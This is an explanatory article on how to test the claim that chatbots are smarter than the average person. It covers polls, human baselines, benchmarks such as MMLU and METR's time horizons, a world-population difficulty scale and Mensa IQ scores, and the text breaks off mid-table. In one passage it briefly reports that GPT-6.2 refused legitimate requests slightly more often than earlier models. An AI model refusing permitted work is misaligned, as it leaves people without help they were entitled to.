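# Is a Chatbot Smarter Than the Average Person? How to Test the Claim

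## What the claim says and who makes it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, has been the best known since its launch in November 2022. Its main rivals are Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. Since ChatGPT's launch, the claim that a chatbot is smarter than the average person has appeared repeatedly in polls, headlines and company statements.

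The claim doesn't specify which chatbot, who the average person is, or what "smarter" means. People who argue about it often disagree on those points without noticing, and evidence that would settle one version of the claim may be irrelevant to another.

### Who believes it

The American public is split. In July 2026 YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Better was the answer of 33%, while 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The poll's margin of error is about 4 points for a single figure and larger for the gap between two figures, so the two views "better" and "worse" could be equally common.

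People have firmer opinions about particular kinds of question, and those opinions differ in ways that a single verdict on "thinking" hides. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% put AI ahead of humans and 18% put it behind. For complex reasoning the figures were 33% and 28%, and for creativity 25% and 37%.

YouGov also asked about narrower groups and famous individuals, and the answers do not form a consistent ranking. AI led the average person by 4 points and the average college professor by 1, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, which would put the average person well ahead of both parties. This happened because supporters of each party rated the other party poorly. 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said so of Joe Biden, while the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only option to come out ahead of AI. Such a poll partly measures what respondents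 think of the people being compared with AI.

People's answers also depend on what they picture when they hear "AI". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. About half of those surveyed did not use chatbots. Many people who answer a question about AI's thinking are therefore judging something they have read about, or something other than a chatbot.

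A second survey avoids that problem by asking only users. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports the results. A polling firm screened 939 US adults in January 2025 and found that 52% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It then gave the full questionnaire to 500 users. Of these, 49% thought the models they used were smarter than them (26% "a lot smarter", 23% "a little"), 18% thought them about as smart, 20% thought them less smart, and 14% did not know.

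Those figures were soon reported as if they applied to all US adults. The technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, although the article itself correctly referred to users. The 47% of adults who did not use the models were not asked the question. Multiplying 52% by 49% gives about 25%, so roughly a quarter of all US adults both used a language model and thought it smarter than themselves. We don't know how non-users would have answered, and there is no reason to assume they would have answered like users, who were younger and better educated on average.

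Respondents also compared the models with themselves, not with the average person. Since 49% placed themselves below the model and only 20% above it, their answers, taken at face value, would put the models somewhat above their median user. That inference works only if people can judge both their own intelligence and the model's, and nobody checked either judgment. Lee Rainie (2025), the center's director, reports that answers differed between groups: 30% of women but 20% of men called the models a lot smarter, and college graduates were more likely than others to call them a lot less smart.

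Confidence in AI drops when a pollster names a practical task. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task the firm asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving medical advice. Help with homework was the only one where the share answering "better" had grown, from 26% to 29%. An earlier poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, used a harder standard, comparing AI with people who do the task professionally. In that poll, 42% thought AI was better at translating languages and 22% thought it was worse, but only 11% thought it was better at conducting therapy and 58% thought it was worse. All of these surveys measure belief, so they are evidence of how common the claim is and how much that varies with the wording, but not of whether it is true.

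People who build or write about AI also make the claim, usually in a stronger or more qualified form. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI and its peers had built systems "smarter than people in many ways". He also called ChatGPT "more powerful than any human who has ever lived", but his next sentence is about the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it, which is a point about reach, not intelligence. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's Chief Futurist, went further in August 2026. According to the summary of an interview, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he thinks society may have "crossed the threshold into an AGI-era without fully recognizing it". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means a machine with human-level ability across most mental tasks.

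Outside the companies, the economics blog Noahpinion says that humankind "has invented machines that are smarter than we are", and adds that intelligence has a different definition for machines than for humans. If so, "smarter than" has no obvious meaning in a comparison between the two until someone defines it.

### Four terms

A large language model is a system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A chatbot is such a model plus any tools the company lets it use, such as web search or a program that runs code. A tester can examine the model alone or the whole chatbot, and the two may perform differently.

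A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. It can be a single test or a composite, such as the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one score.

Most benchmark scores only compare models with each other. Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of workplace tasks, has one. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, which rise or fall with the results of head-to-head comparisons. The human baseline is 1000, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 1861, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. If the scale follows the chess convention, that gap means a judge would prefer the model's work to the human work more than 99 times in 100.

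That is a large margin over some group of people, but whether it applies to the average person depends on who was in the group. The same model score would give a different margin over professionals, students or a random sample of adults.

### Which chatbot

A product name alone is not enough to identify the model somebody tested. In late November 2026, OpenAI began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation to ChatGPT's main Chat tab (Levytam, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, 2026). Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got it, but users of Free and the cheaper Go plan did not, and OpenAI gave them no date (Schock, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, 2026). At the same time, the company set a retirement date for the older GPT-5.6, and users who thought the replacement was worse complained (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). Two people who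 open ChatGPT on the same day may therefore be using different models, and a test result from the summer may describe a model that neither of them can still use.

A newer version of a chatbot may do some things worse than the old one, so earlier results don't necessarily hold as a minimum. Schock, summarizing OpenAI's own tests, writes that GPT-6.2 made far fewer false statements than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported errors. On other factual questions its error rate was about the same, and it refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

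The free version is the one most people know. In the January 2025 Elon survey, 80% of users said they used free versions, and only 4% paid for a subscription themselves. Those shares may have changed, but a claim about "the chatbot people use" needs justification if it is based on the most expensive plan.

Even the same version of a model can give quite different results depending on its effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. Testers measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. Scores on the Intelligence Index ranged from 58 to 66, and the highest setting used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest (143.7 million against 13.1 million).

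Differences of this kind can reverse a ranking. On AA-Briefcase, another test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting scored 146 Elo points above the rival model Claude Fable 5, but at medium it scored 104 points below. DeepLearning.AI notes in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* that Opus 5 has five levels and defaults to "high", two levels below the maximum. Published scores often come from the maximum setting, so they show what the model can do when somebody pays for the extra work.

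Tools also affect what a test measures. A chatbot that uses web search to answer a question about the capital of Burkina Faso has shown that it can look the answer up, which most people with a phone can also do. Access to tools varies by plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro users, but not Free and Go users, can have the program act whenever a new email arrives. A report of a test should state which tools were on.

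Sometimes the model that answers is not the one being tested. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 could pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 on its own, while others counted refusals and substitutions as part of the result because customers would encounter them too. Both methods are defensible, but the second is the relevant one for a claim about a product that people use.

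The same article mentions another model, Claude Mythos 5, which outside testers could not evaluate because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Results from unreleased models can be real and important, since they show what some existing system can do. But a speaker who cites them to support "chatbots are smarter than the average person" is talking about a different system from the chatbots the public can use.

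An adequate description would specify, for example, GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT's Chat tab, on a Plus plan, at the default setting, with web search off, on a stated date. This wording is clumsy, but it would let another person repeat the test.

### Four meanings of "smarter"

Even if "the chatbot" means exactly that and "the average person" means the median US adult, whom half of adults outperform, the claim that the chatbot is smarter can still mean at least four things.

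| Meaning of "smarter" | The claim rewritten | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knows more facts | The chatbot answers more general-knowledge questions correctly than the median US adult does from memory. | A broad sample of questions, fixed in advance; answers from a representative group of adults without help; a rule for penalizing wrong guesses |
| Scores higher on a named test | The chatbot scores higher than the median US adult on one particular reasoning test. | The name and version of the test; scores from a representative group on the same questions; a check that the model did not meet the questions or answers in training |
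| Does more kinds of mental task better | The chatbot outperforms the median US adult on at least 15 of 20 kinds of mental task. | A list of tasks that nobody adjusted after seeing results; a human baseline for each; all 20 results, including the losses |
| Has more general intelligence | The chatbot has more of the general ability that people bring to unfamiliar problems than the median US adult has. | A definition of that ability; evidence that the tests measure the same thing in a chatbot as in a person; results on problems unlike those in training |

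Of these claims, the one about facts implies the least about the mind, because a person can know a great deal and reason badly. An article in Scientific American makes this distinction for AI. It says that advanced models have trained on more science and literature than any human has read and that they reason extraordinarily well in limited domains, but it treats flexible reasoning across many domains as a separate matter. The YouGov figures show that public opinion is also most favorable to AI on knowledge.

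A claim about a named test is the easiest kind to verify because it covers only that test, taken under specific conditions. It is also the easiest to inflate, since people repeating it can leave out the test's name and turn "scored higher on a reasoning test" into "reasons better".

Altman's phrase "in many ways" fits the third meaning, which is probably also what most people intend when they have been impressed by a chatbot on a range of chores. Under this meaning, the result depends heavily on which tasks are listed. A list of twenty kinds of task that all consist of reading a question and typing an answer will favor a program built to do that. A list that includes following a long film, or learning an unfamiliar game by playing it, may give a different count. Because no list is neutral, it has to be public and fixed before the test.

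In its strongest versions, the claim is that chatbots have general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California San Diego, answer yes. A reply on the website of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that "Benchmark success per se does not entail general intelligence". The two sides disagree less about scores than about what scores can show. The answer also depends on how intelligence is defined. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and by that definition a high score that came from enormous amounts of practice counts for little.

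Support for one meaning of the claim is not necessarily support for another. A YouGov respondent can consistently say that AI does better than humans on factual questions and worse on creative ones. A researcher can also accept that a chatbot outscores most adults on twenty tests and still doubt that it has more general intelligence than they do.

### The usual evidence

People who defend the claim mostly rely on three kinds of evidence. One is a score on a test designed for humans, such as a school or professional exam, or an IQ test, which compares a person with others of the same age. A report that a chatbot has a certain IQ is a claim about its score on a particular test, though readers commonly take it as a claim about general intelligence.

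The second kind is collections of benchmarks, which give the most direct evidence of how many sorts of task a chatbot does well. The third is conversation. Its formal version goes back to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass as human in a text exchange, as Johnson recounts in the university's article on the San Diego researchers. The informal version is the impression a chatbot leaves after half an hour of use. Most of the users in the Elon survey probably relied on that impression when they compared the program with themselves.

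## Choosing the people who stand for the average

Each user in the Elon survey compared the program only with themselves, a sample of one. To test a claim about the average person, a tester needs more people and has to decide whom to include and how to combine their answers into a single human score. Those decisions can change whether the chatbot beats the average person, even when the chatbot's score stays the same.

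### Which people, and which average

The sample that represents "the average person" could come from one country or the whole world. It could include children, and it could exclude people who left school early. A question about the US Congress is easier for Americans than for a sample of the world's adults, and a question that needs algebra is easier for people who stayed in school long enough to learn it. A sample of everyone alive would include infants, who would fail every written question and lower the average human score.

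The mean and median scores of a population can differ. Suppose five people take a test and score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90. The median is 30, but the score of 90 raises the mean to 40. A chatbot that scores 36 beats four of the five people but falls below the mean. If "smarter than the average person" means "ahead of at least half of people", the median is the right figure.

A tester also has to decide whether the human score represents one typical person or the combined effort of several. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right about 99% of the time. A chatbot that is right 65% of the time would beat the individual but lose to the vote. Real people tend to share the same misconceptions, so the gain from voting is usually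 smaller than this. A paper that reports "human performance" may mean any of these three measures.

### Two human scores on one test

The MMLU test shows how much the choice of people matters. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

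The paper's figure for ordinary people, 34.5% correct, comes from unspecialized workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate, and nobody took the whole test to produce it. For each exam that supplied questions, the researchers looked for the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they could not find that figure, they made an educated guess.

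If a model scored 60%, one journalist could report that it beats humans by 25 points and another that it trails them by 30, and both would be citing the same paper correctly.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was actually in that position. It scored 43.9%, about 9 points above the crowd workers. Correcting for guessing widens the gap. If people and models guess blindly whenever they don't know an answer, the share they know is the score minus 25, divided by 75, or about 13% for the workers and 25% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 could describe the order of operations in arithmetic without consistently applying it, and it did worse on elementary mathematics (29.9%) than on college medicine (47.4%). Anyone who judged it by the lower human figure would have had to conclude that it had more knowledge and problem-solving ability than ordinary people.

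Neither figure describes the average person. Hendrycks and colleagues report the crowd workers' score in a single sentence, without giving the number of workers, their education or what they earned for a correct answer. Their score was close to guessing, perhaps because they found the questions hard or because they hurried. The expert figure assumes top-level performance in all 57 subjects, but no doctor is also among the best test-takers in law, chemistry and accounting. It is closer to what a panel of specialists would score if each answered only the questions in their own field.

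The choice of people no longer matters on MMLU, because no plausible sample of ordinary adults would outscore current leading models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts leading models at around 90% by late 2024, which is 55 points above the crowd workers and level with the expert estimate. The test is now saturated, meaning that the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, leading models now score above 87%, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which summarizes Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The choice of people still determines the answer on tests where models score in the middle.

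### What human baselines usually look like

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 of them had a human baseline. One of the 49 included a time limit for participants, and another included their screen resolution.

Where baselines exist, they are often weak. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed them in a 2025 position paper that calls for more rigor and transparency. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the common faults are small samples, convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and it can skew the comparison either way. Graduate students probably do better than most adults on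 written tests, which makes a chatbot look worse, while crowd workers who rush through the questions make it look better.

Better reporting would at least let readers see such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks AI developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them and what qualifications those people had. Developers must also justify the figure that summarizes the human scores if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. MMLU's expert estimate would need such a justification because it is based on people at the 95th percentile, while the model's score is its average accuracy.

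Even a well-chosen sample can mislead if the answer key does not match what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew 30 questions at random from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to 117 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 for each answer option, then rated their confidence. Their responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on whether a remark is supportive, where random guessing would give 50%.

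One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average, and their ratings varied widely. A chatbot that answered "unsupportive" would be marked correct and most participants would not, although it is hard to see what they had missed. If a chatbot matched the official answers on 90% of such questions, it would be 20 points ahead of the average participant, but some unknown part of that lead would come from agreeing with whoever wrote the key.

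The researchers chose these benchmarks because the tasks are subjective. The tasks cover moral judgment, irony, dark humor and inferences about what other people believe. The 69.7% figure therefore does not apply to chemistry or arithmetic, where an official answer can be right even if most people get it wrong.

Ying and colleagues also object to the common practice of treating the majority vote of human annotators as the correct answer. If 70% of people call a remark ironic and the answer key accepts only "ironic", the average person scores 70% on that question, while a program that always predicts the most common answer scores 100%. The program gave the same answer as most people, so its higher score is little evidence that it understands irony better.

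### Skilled professionals or schooled adults

Some testers deliberately choose people who are far from average. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A task's length is the time skilled people need for it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The people who provide these times, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

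Average adults could not provide such a yardstick. One of the tasks, counted as eight hours of work, is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Most adults would never finish it, so they would have no completion times to record. METR's choice of people is sensible for its purpose, which is to find out how much of skilled software work AI can do.

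A model that outperforms these professionals on their own tasks would also outperform the median adult on those tasks, but a model that loses to the professionals could be above or below the median adult. The first case has become more relevant, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on this kind of work. The result would still apply only to software, which makes up a small part of what people do with their minds.

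How long a task is judged to take also depends on which experts are timed. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained METR's own code on a handful of real issues from that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so the researchers suggest that time horizons describe the work of a person who is new to the project.

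METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, using the geometric mean, which suits times that range from minutes to many hours. In its two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues exclude the failures partly because many seemed irrelevant to AI. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up early because the payment scheme rewarded them for moving on to another task. But the researchers acknowledge that excluding failures makes the human times too short and may understate what the models can do.

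*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of how they compare with people.

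Expert samples stay small partly because they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Ordinary adults cost less per hour, and a test of everyday reasoning takes minutes, so a claim about the average person is much cheaper to check than a claim about experts.

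Google DeepMind has proposed a sample that comes closer to ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), its framework for testing AI on ten mental abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the US means a high school degree. The researchers want to sample widely and to learn how systems will do in real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

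The education rule raises the median that a chatbot has to beat. Suppose a fifth of a country's adults did not finish upper secondary school, and all of them would score below everyone else. Excluding them would put the median of the remaining group at the 60th percentile of all adults. If half the adults had not finished, it would be at the 75th. These figures are upper limits, because many people who left school early would outscore many who stayed. The effect grows with the share of adults who did not finish, so it is small in countries where nearly everyone does. A chatbot that scores slightly below DeepMind's median could still be ahead of the median adult.

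Burnell and colleagues also describe several possible bars within the sample. A system could be required to exceed the median on every ability, or to reach the 99th percentile on every one. A stricter test would compare it with the best person in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They say that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the sample, but it would beat a different half on each ability, so the share of people it beats on all ten could be much smaller. The framework is a plan for collecting human data, so it does not yet show where any chatbot falls.

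### A scale based on everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues want to build a scale that ranks questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them. A tester could then place any question or chatbot on the scale without recruiting new people each time.

They start with questions that many people have already answered, and keep only those that need no pictures:

- PISA, an international school test: 64 questions from 2009, answered by 15-year-olds in 57 countries.
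- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 9 to 14: 300 questions from 2003 and 2011.
- ICAR, a free alternative to commercial intelligence tests: 25 questions, with results from several groups. The original group had nearly 97,000 people with an average age of 26, about three quarters of them in the US.
- UK Biobank, a British health study: 13 reasoning questions with a two-minute limit, answered by 168,415 people from a cohort recruited between the ages of 40 and 69.
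- ReliabilityBench, a test of how reliable language models are: 401 questions, answered by 189 residents of the US and the UK.

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so the researchers use a language model to estimate how people worldwide would do. They describe the group that took the test, give the question with its answer and the group's success rate, and ask what percentage of the world's people would answer correctly. This estimate is p. For example, 19% of the PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. To extend that result to the whole world, the estimate has to account for the fact that many adults have forgotten their school mathematics, that some never learned it, and that health and age affect performance.

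The difficulty level L then follows from a formula:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that half the world can answer has p = 0.5 and L of about 0.30, because 10 to the power of −0.30 is about 0.5. A question that one person in twenty can answer has p = 0.05 and L of about 1.30. The second question is exactly one level higher because success on it is ten times rarer. Level 2 corresponds to one person in a hundred and level 5 to one in 100,000.

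Everything from "anyone can do this" to "half of humanity can do this" lies between 0 and 0.30 on this scale, and the rest of the scale distinguishes between levels of success that fewer and fewer people reach. It is therefore better suited to showing how far a chatbot exceeds most people than to showing whether it has just passed the middle. Some published levels may also come from an older formula, L = log_B(√B/p), which Romero and colleagues still use in part of their analysis. It gives values exactly half a level higher (0.80 and 1.80 in the two examples), so it helps to check which formula was used.

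Romero and colleagues found that a level did not mean the same thing for every ability, as it should. A language model rated the questions using rubrics from an earlier framework called ADeLe, which score how much a question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. The researchers then grouped the questions by the ability each demanded most and compared the rated levels with the estimated difficulty for the world's population. If the base B were 10 for every ability, each extra level would cut the share of people who succeed to a tenth, but the actual bases varied a great deal.

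| Ability | Base B | Going up two levels divides the share of people who succeed by about | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | 1,021 | 0.65 |
| Attention and scanning | 17.19 | 295 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.70 | 45 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 26 | 0.77 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.17 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 2.99 | 9 | 0.12 |
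| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1.6 | 0.67 |

A chatbot that moves from level 1 to level 3 in knowledge has therefore passed far more people than one that does the same in comprehension. After adjusting for this, the researchers conclude that current AI stands higher relative to humans in knowledge than in other abilities. The bases are rough estimates, each taken from a straight line through at most five averages. R², which is 1 when the line fits perfectly, is as low as 0.12 in one case. For reasoning about other people's minds, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions.

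Romero and colleagues checked the accuracy of the language models' estimates on a problem with a known answer. They told five models how one subgroup had done on a question, such as the younger participants or the pupils of one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. The models were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

The paper compares those errors with the error that results from assuming the whole group did exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR that error was 0.068, and the best model cut it by more than half. On TIMSS it was 0.129. The best model's error was 0.121, and three of the five models did worse than making no adjustment. The unadjusted rates also correlated more strongly with the true difficulty of the TIMSS questions (0.83) than any model's estimates did (0.71 at best).

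An error in the estimated share matters more for hard questions than for easy ones. If the true share is 0.05 and the estimate is off by 0.03, the level could come out anywhere from 1.10 to 1.70. At a true share of 0.5, the same error hardly changes the level. But an error of 0.12 is serious even at 0.5, because the estimate could be as low as 0.38 or as high as 0.62, and we couldn't tell whether most people would succeed.

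Extending the method to the whole world is also a much larger step than the one tested in this check, which went from one subgroup of ICAR's mostly young, mostly American participants to all of them. The check therefore provides little evidence about adults who never went to school. On TIMSS, the models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in one cluster of countries, which included the US, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The researchers take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance increases, and not at random. They may be right, but a scale for the world's population has to work in the places where most people live.

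The models also disagreed about how many people worldwide would answer questions correctly. For a set of TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's worldwide estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the world's population, so it is not known which estimates are closer to the truth.

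Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that measuring AI on a scale AI helped to make is circular. They compare it to using the average human foot as a unit of length. Once people agree on the unit, they can measure anything with it, including feet. The analogy is fair as a defense of the unit. But knowing whether a particular foot is longer than average requires measuring real feet, and here a language model estimated the average.

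They also point out that the world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI can reach "human level" on this scale more easily than on one based on educated, healthy adults. A chatbot could outperform half of humanity and still do worse than half of US adults. To test a claim about US adults, a tester can avoid the extrapolation by giving the questions to a representative sample of them.

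## Giving a chatbot an IQ test

The makers of an IQ test give it to a sample of the population before anyone uses it to judge individuals. A tester can then give the same questions to a chatbot and look up what share of people it outscored. This makes an IQ score the most convenient evidence for the claim that a chatbot is smarter than the average person. However, the comparison is valid only if the chatbot has not seen the questions before and a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

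### From raw score to percentile

Test makers write more questions than they need, try them out, and drop those that don't separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones. They then give the final version to a norming sample, a group that resembles the population in traits such as sex, education and region. Choosing this group raises the same problems as choosing any other human baseline. For each age group, they calculate the average raw score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average.

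A person's z-score is the number of standard deviations between their raw score and the average for their age, and the IQ follows from it:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose 25-year-olds average 30 points with a standard deviation of 6. A 25-year-old who scores 42 is two standard deviations above average, so z = 2 and the IQ is 130. If 75-year-olds average 24 points with the same standard deviation, a 75-year-old who scores 42 has z = 3 and an IQ of 145. A chatbot has no age, so the tester has to choose an age group to compare it with.

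An IQ is a position in a ranking, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. Because scores roughly follow a bell curve, each IQ corresponds to a percentile, the share of people who score lower.

| IQ | z | People who score lower | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −1 | 15.9% | 5 in 6 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 116 | 1.07 | 85.7% | 1 in 7 |
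| 130 | 2 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 99.2% | 1 in 122 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.87% | 1 in 741 |
| 151 | 3.4 | 99.97% | 1 in 2,970 |

News reports about chatbots sometimes convert IQ scores to percentiles incorrectly. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts an IQ of 130 in the top 1% of people. About 2.3% of people reach 130, and the top 1% begins at about 135. The 99% figure in the headline is the right percentile for the model's score of 136.

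The last rows of the table come from the bell curve formula, since nobody has counted enough people to check them. A norming sample of 2,000 would contain about three people above 145 and, on average, fewer than one above 151.

### Tracking AI's scores

Many headlines about a chatbot's IQ originate from Tracking AI, a website run by the US journalist Maxim Lott. The public test he uses comes from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. According to Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, the page that hosts it, the test has 35 visual puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. The sample puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker picks one of six shapes to complete the pattern. Each correct answer earns a point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. Results range only from 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional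 one.

In early 2024, chatbots did so badly on the images that they got no score. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), an account of those first trials, explains that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. So Lott described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85.

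Other models did worse than 13, where Mensa Norway gives no score. Lott noticed that each question near the bottom of the scale was worth 3 IQ points and subtracted 3 for every further mistake. The scores that Tracking AI has published since then fit a single straight line:

IQ = 46 + 3 × (number of correct answers)

Thirteen correct answers give an IQ of 85, and 35 give 151. OpenAI's o1, which got 25 right in September 2024 according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, scores 121. Random guessing among six options gets about 5.8 questions right, which gives an IQ of about 63.5. About 99% of people score above that, so a chatbot's score in the sixties may look like a measurement of very low ability when random guessing would produce about the same score.

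By September 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had answered all 35 questions correctly in each of their last seven runs, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Tracking AI gave both an IQ of 151. Mensa Norway's own scale stops at 145, so the last six points come from extending a straight line past the human norms. "At least 145" would describe the result better, and it is still far above average. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 145.

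Tracking AI gives some models the puzzles as images and others as written descriptions, and the format can greatly affect the score. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that one 2025 model, o1 Pro, scored 122 from descriptions and 86 from images, which put it at the 93rd and 18th percentiles. Whoever writes a description has already examined the drawing and decided which features to mention, which a human test-taker has to do unaided. This help no longer explains the strongest models' high scores, since GPT-6 Astra got its perfect result from the images.

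Tracking AI also has a second set of questions that it doesn't publish. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that several versions of GPT-5.6, including one that worked from images, scored 136 on that test in July 2026. They were the first models to pass 130. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between about 117 and 123.

### Contamination

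Lott wrote the unpublished questions to find out whether o1's score on the public test came partly from memory. The Mensa Norway puzzles are freely available on the web, so they may be in a model's training data. Testers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers are in that data. A psychologist would throw out a person's result for a similar reason if that person had read the answer key. The 网易 article could itself contaminate the test, because it prints puzzle 33, which only two models on Tracking AI's list had solved, and its answer. A model trained on that page could get the puzzle right without working out the pattern.

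Comparing scores on the public and unpublished questions gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The older models' scores come from CryptoSlate. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public questions comes from 网易 and its score on the unpublished questions from ETtoday, two months apart.

| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
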